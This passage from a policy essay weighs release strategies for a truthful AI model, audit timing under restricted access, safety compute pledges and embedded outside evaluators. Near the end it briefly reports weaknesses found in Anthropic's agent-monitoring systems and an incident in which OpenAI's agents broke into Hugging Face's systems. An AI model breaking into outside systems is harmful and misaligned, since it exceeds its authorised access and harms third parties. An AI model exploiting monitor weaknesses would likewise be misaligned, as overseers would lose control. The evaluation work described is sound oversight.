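Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions:

- Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them.
- Early access for selected defenders, followed by open release, was best in 31.3%.
- Controlled access was best in 18.3%.
- Open weights with minimal restrictions were best in 6.8%.

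These shares depend on the range of assumptions and are not probabilities that each policy is right. When Commey widened the range, controlled access came out best in 32.3% of cases.

The model covers misuse and defence, not investment, but the same question applies to rival developers. A large rival that would match a truthful model in four months gains at most four months from its open weights. A small company with no research team might never match it without them. Open weights would therefore most help small companies, which spend little on training larger models. This makes a large effect on investment through rivals less likely, but nobody has measured it.

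Commey also calculated when a period of restricted access achieves anything. If selected users finish their work at a rate μ, and outsiders find a substitute at a rate λ, the chance that the selected users finish first, within a period of length τ, is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

Suppose auditors need two months on average to check a truthful model, rivals need four months to match it, and the laboratory holds it back for three months. The auditors then have a 60% chance of finishing before rivals match the model or the laboratory releases it. An unlimited delay would raise that chance to only 67%, while cutting the average audit to one month would raise it to 78% with the same three-month delay. A laboratory that wants a check before release should therefore hire more auditors before it considers a longer delay.

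A company's preference is a poor guide to which option is best. Commey notes that controlled access protects subscription revenue even when it makes nobody safer, and that open release can undercut a competitor.

### Other measures

A lab can easily make modest claims when it launches a model, but there is no evidence that this reduces investment. OpenAI called ChatGPT a research preview and warned about its false answers, and an investment boom still followed.

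There is a stronger case for releasing a model only after a rival has shown the same ability, because most of the investment that followed would have come anyway. The main example is Anthropic's handling of Claude's release in 2022 and 2023, but it doesn't show how large the effect was. The rule also lets the least cautious company set the date, and if every company followed it, none would release first. It is harder to apply to truthfulness than to most abilities, because a company needs a long trial to tell whether a rival's model makes as few false claims as its own.

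Companies can also commit computing power or revenue to safety. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on aligning superintelligence over the next four years. Sutskever and Leike, who led the work, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded their team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and Fortune reported that it never received the promised share.

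OpenAI's pledge would have mattered less over time even if the company had kept it. If a company's computing power doubles every year, 20% of its present stock is only 1.25% of what it will have in four years. A promise to spend a fifth of the revenue from a truthful model on safety would instead grow with sales. It would cut the money available for scaling by up to 20% and increase the benefit to safety, provided the company would not have spent that money on safety anyway. Outsiders would need better accounts to check such a promise. For example, Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research computing went to safety rests on best-effort labels for a single week, according to Gan.

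No evidence shows that such commitments lower investment in scaling, and Gan's model of racing labs suggests that companies might partly offset them. When Gan required every lab in the model to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe fell from 75% to about 54%. But the labs also raised the share they spent on capability research from 50% to 75%, leaving none to serve customers. Real companies would probably raise that share less because they need revenue from customers, which the labs' objective in the model leaves out.

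Outside evaluators have begun working inside AI companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes two trials. In March 2026, a member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei and Altman have since committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to employees'.

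There is no evidence that such evaluations lower investment, and a favorable report could raise it by reassuring customers. Their main use here is to help companies wait together. Nobody outside Anthropic can now confirm when it had planned to start pretraining or when it does start, as Tech Trenches complains. Evaluators with access to its records could confirm both dates, and Charnock and colleagues suggest evaluators might check compliance with future agreements on pacing. Evaluators could also tell rivals whether a company is hiding a more capable model, without showing that model to investors.

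A laboratory can also add truthfulness training to a model already on sale instead of saving it for the launch of a more capable one. Users then get fewer false answers without waiting, and investors get less evidence that a larger model would be worth building. If 10 million people each read 20 unhedged claims a day, cutting the rate of negligent falsehoods from 1% to 0.1% would spare them about 54 million falsehoods a month. But revenue would still rise wherever errors had kept customers from buying, and no company has tested whether this kind of release attracts less investment than a full launch.
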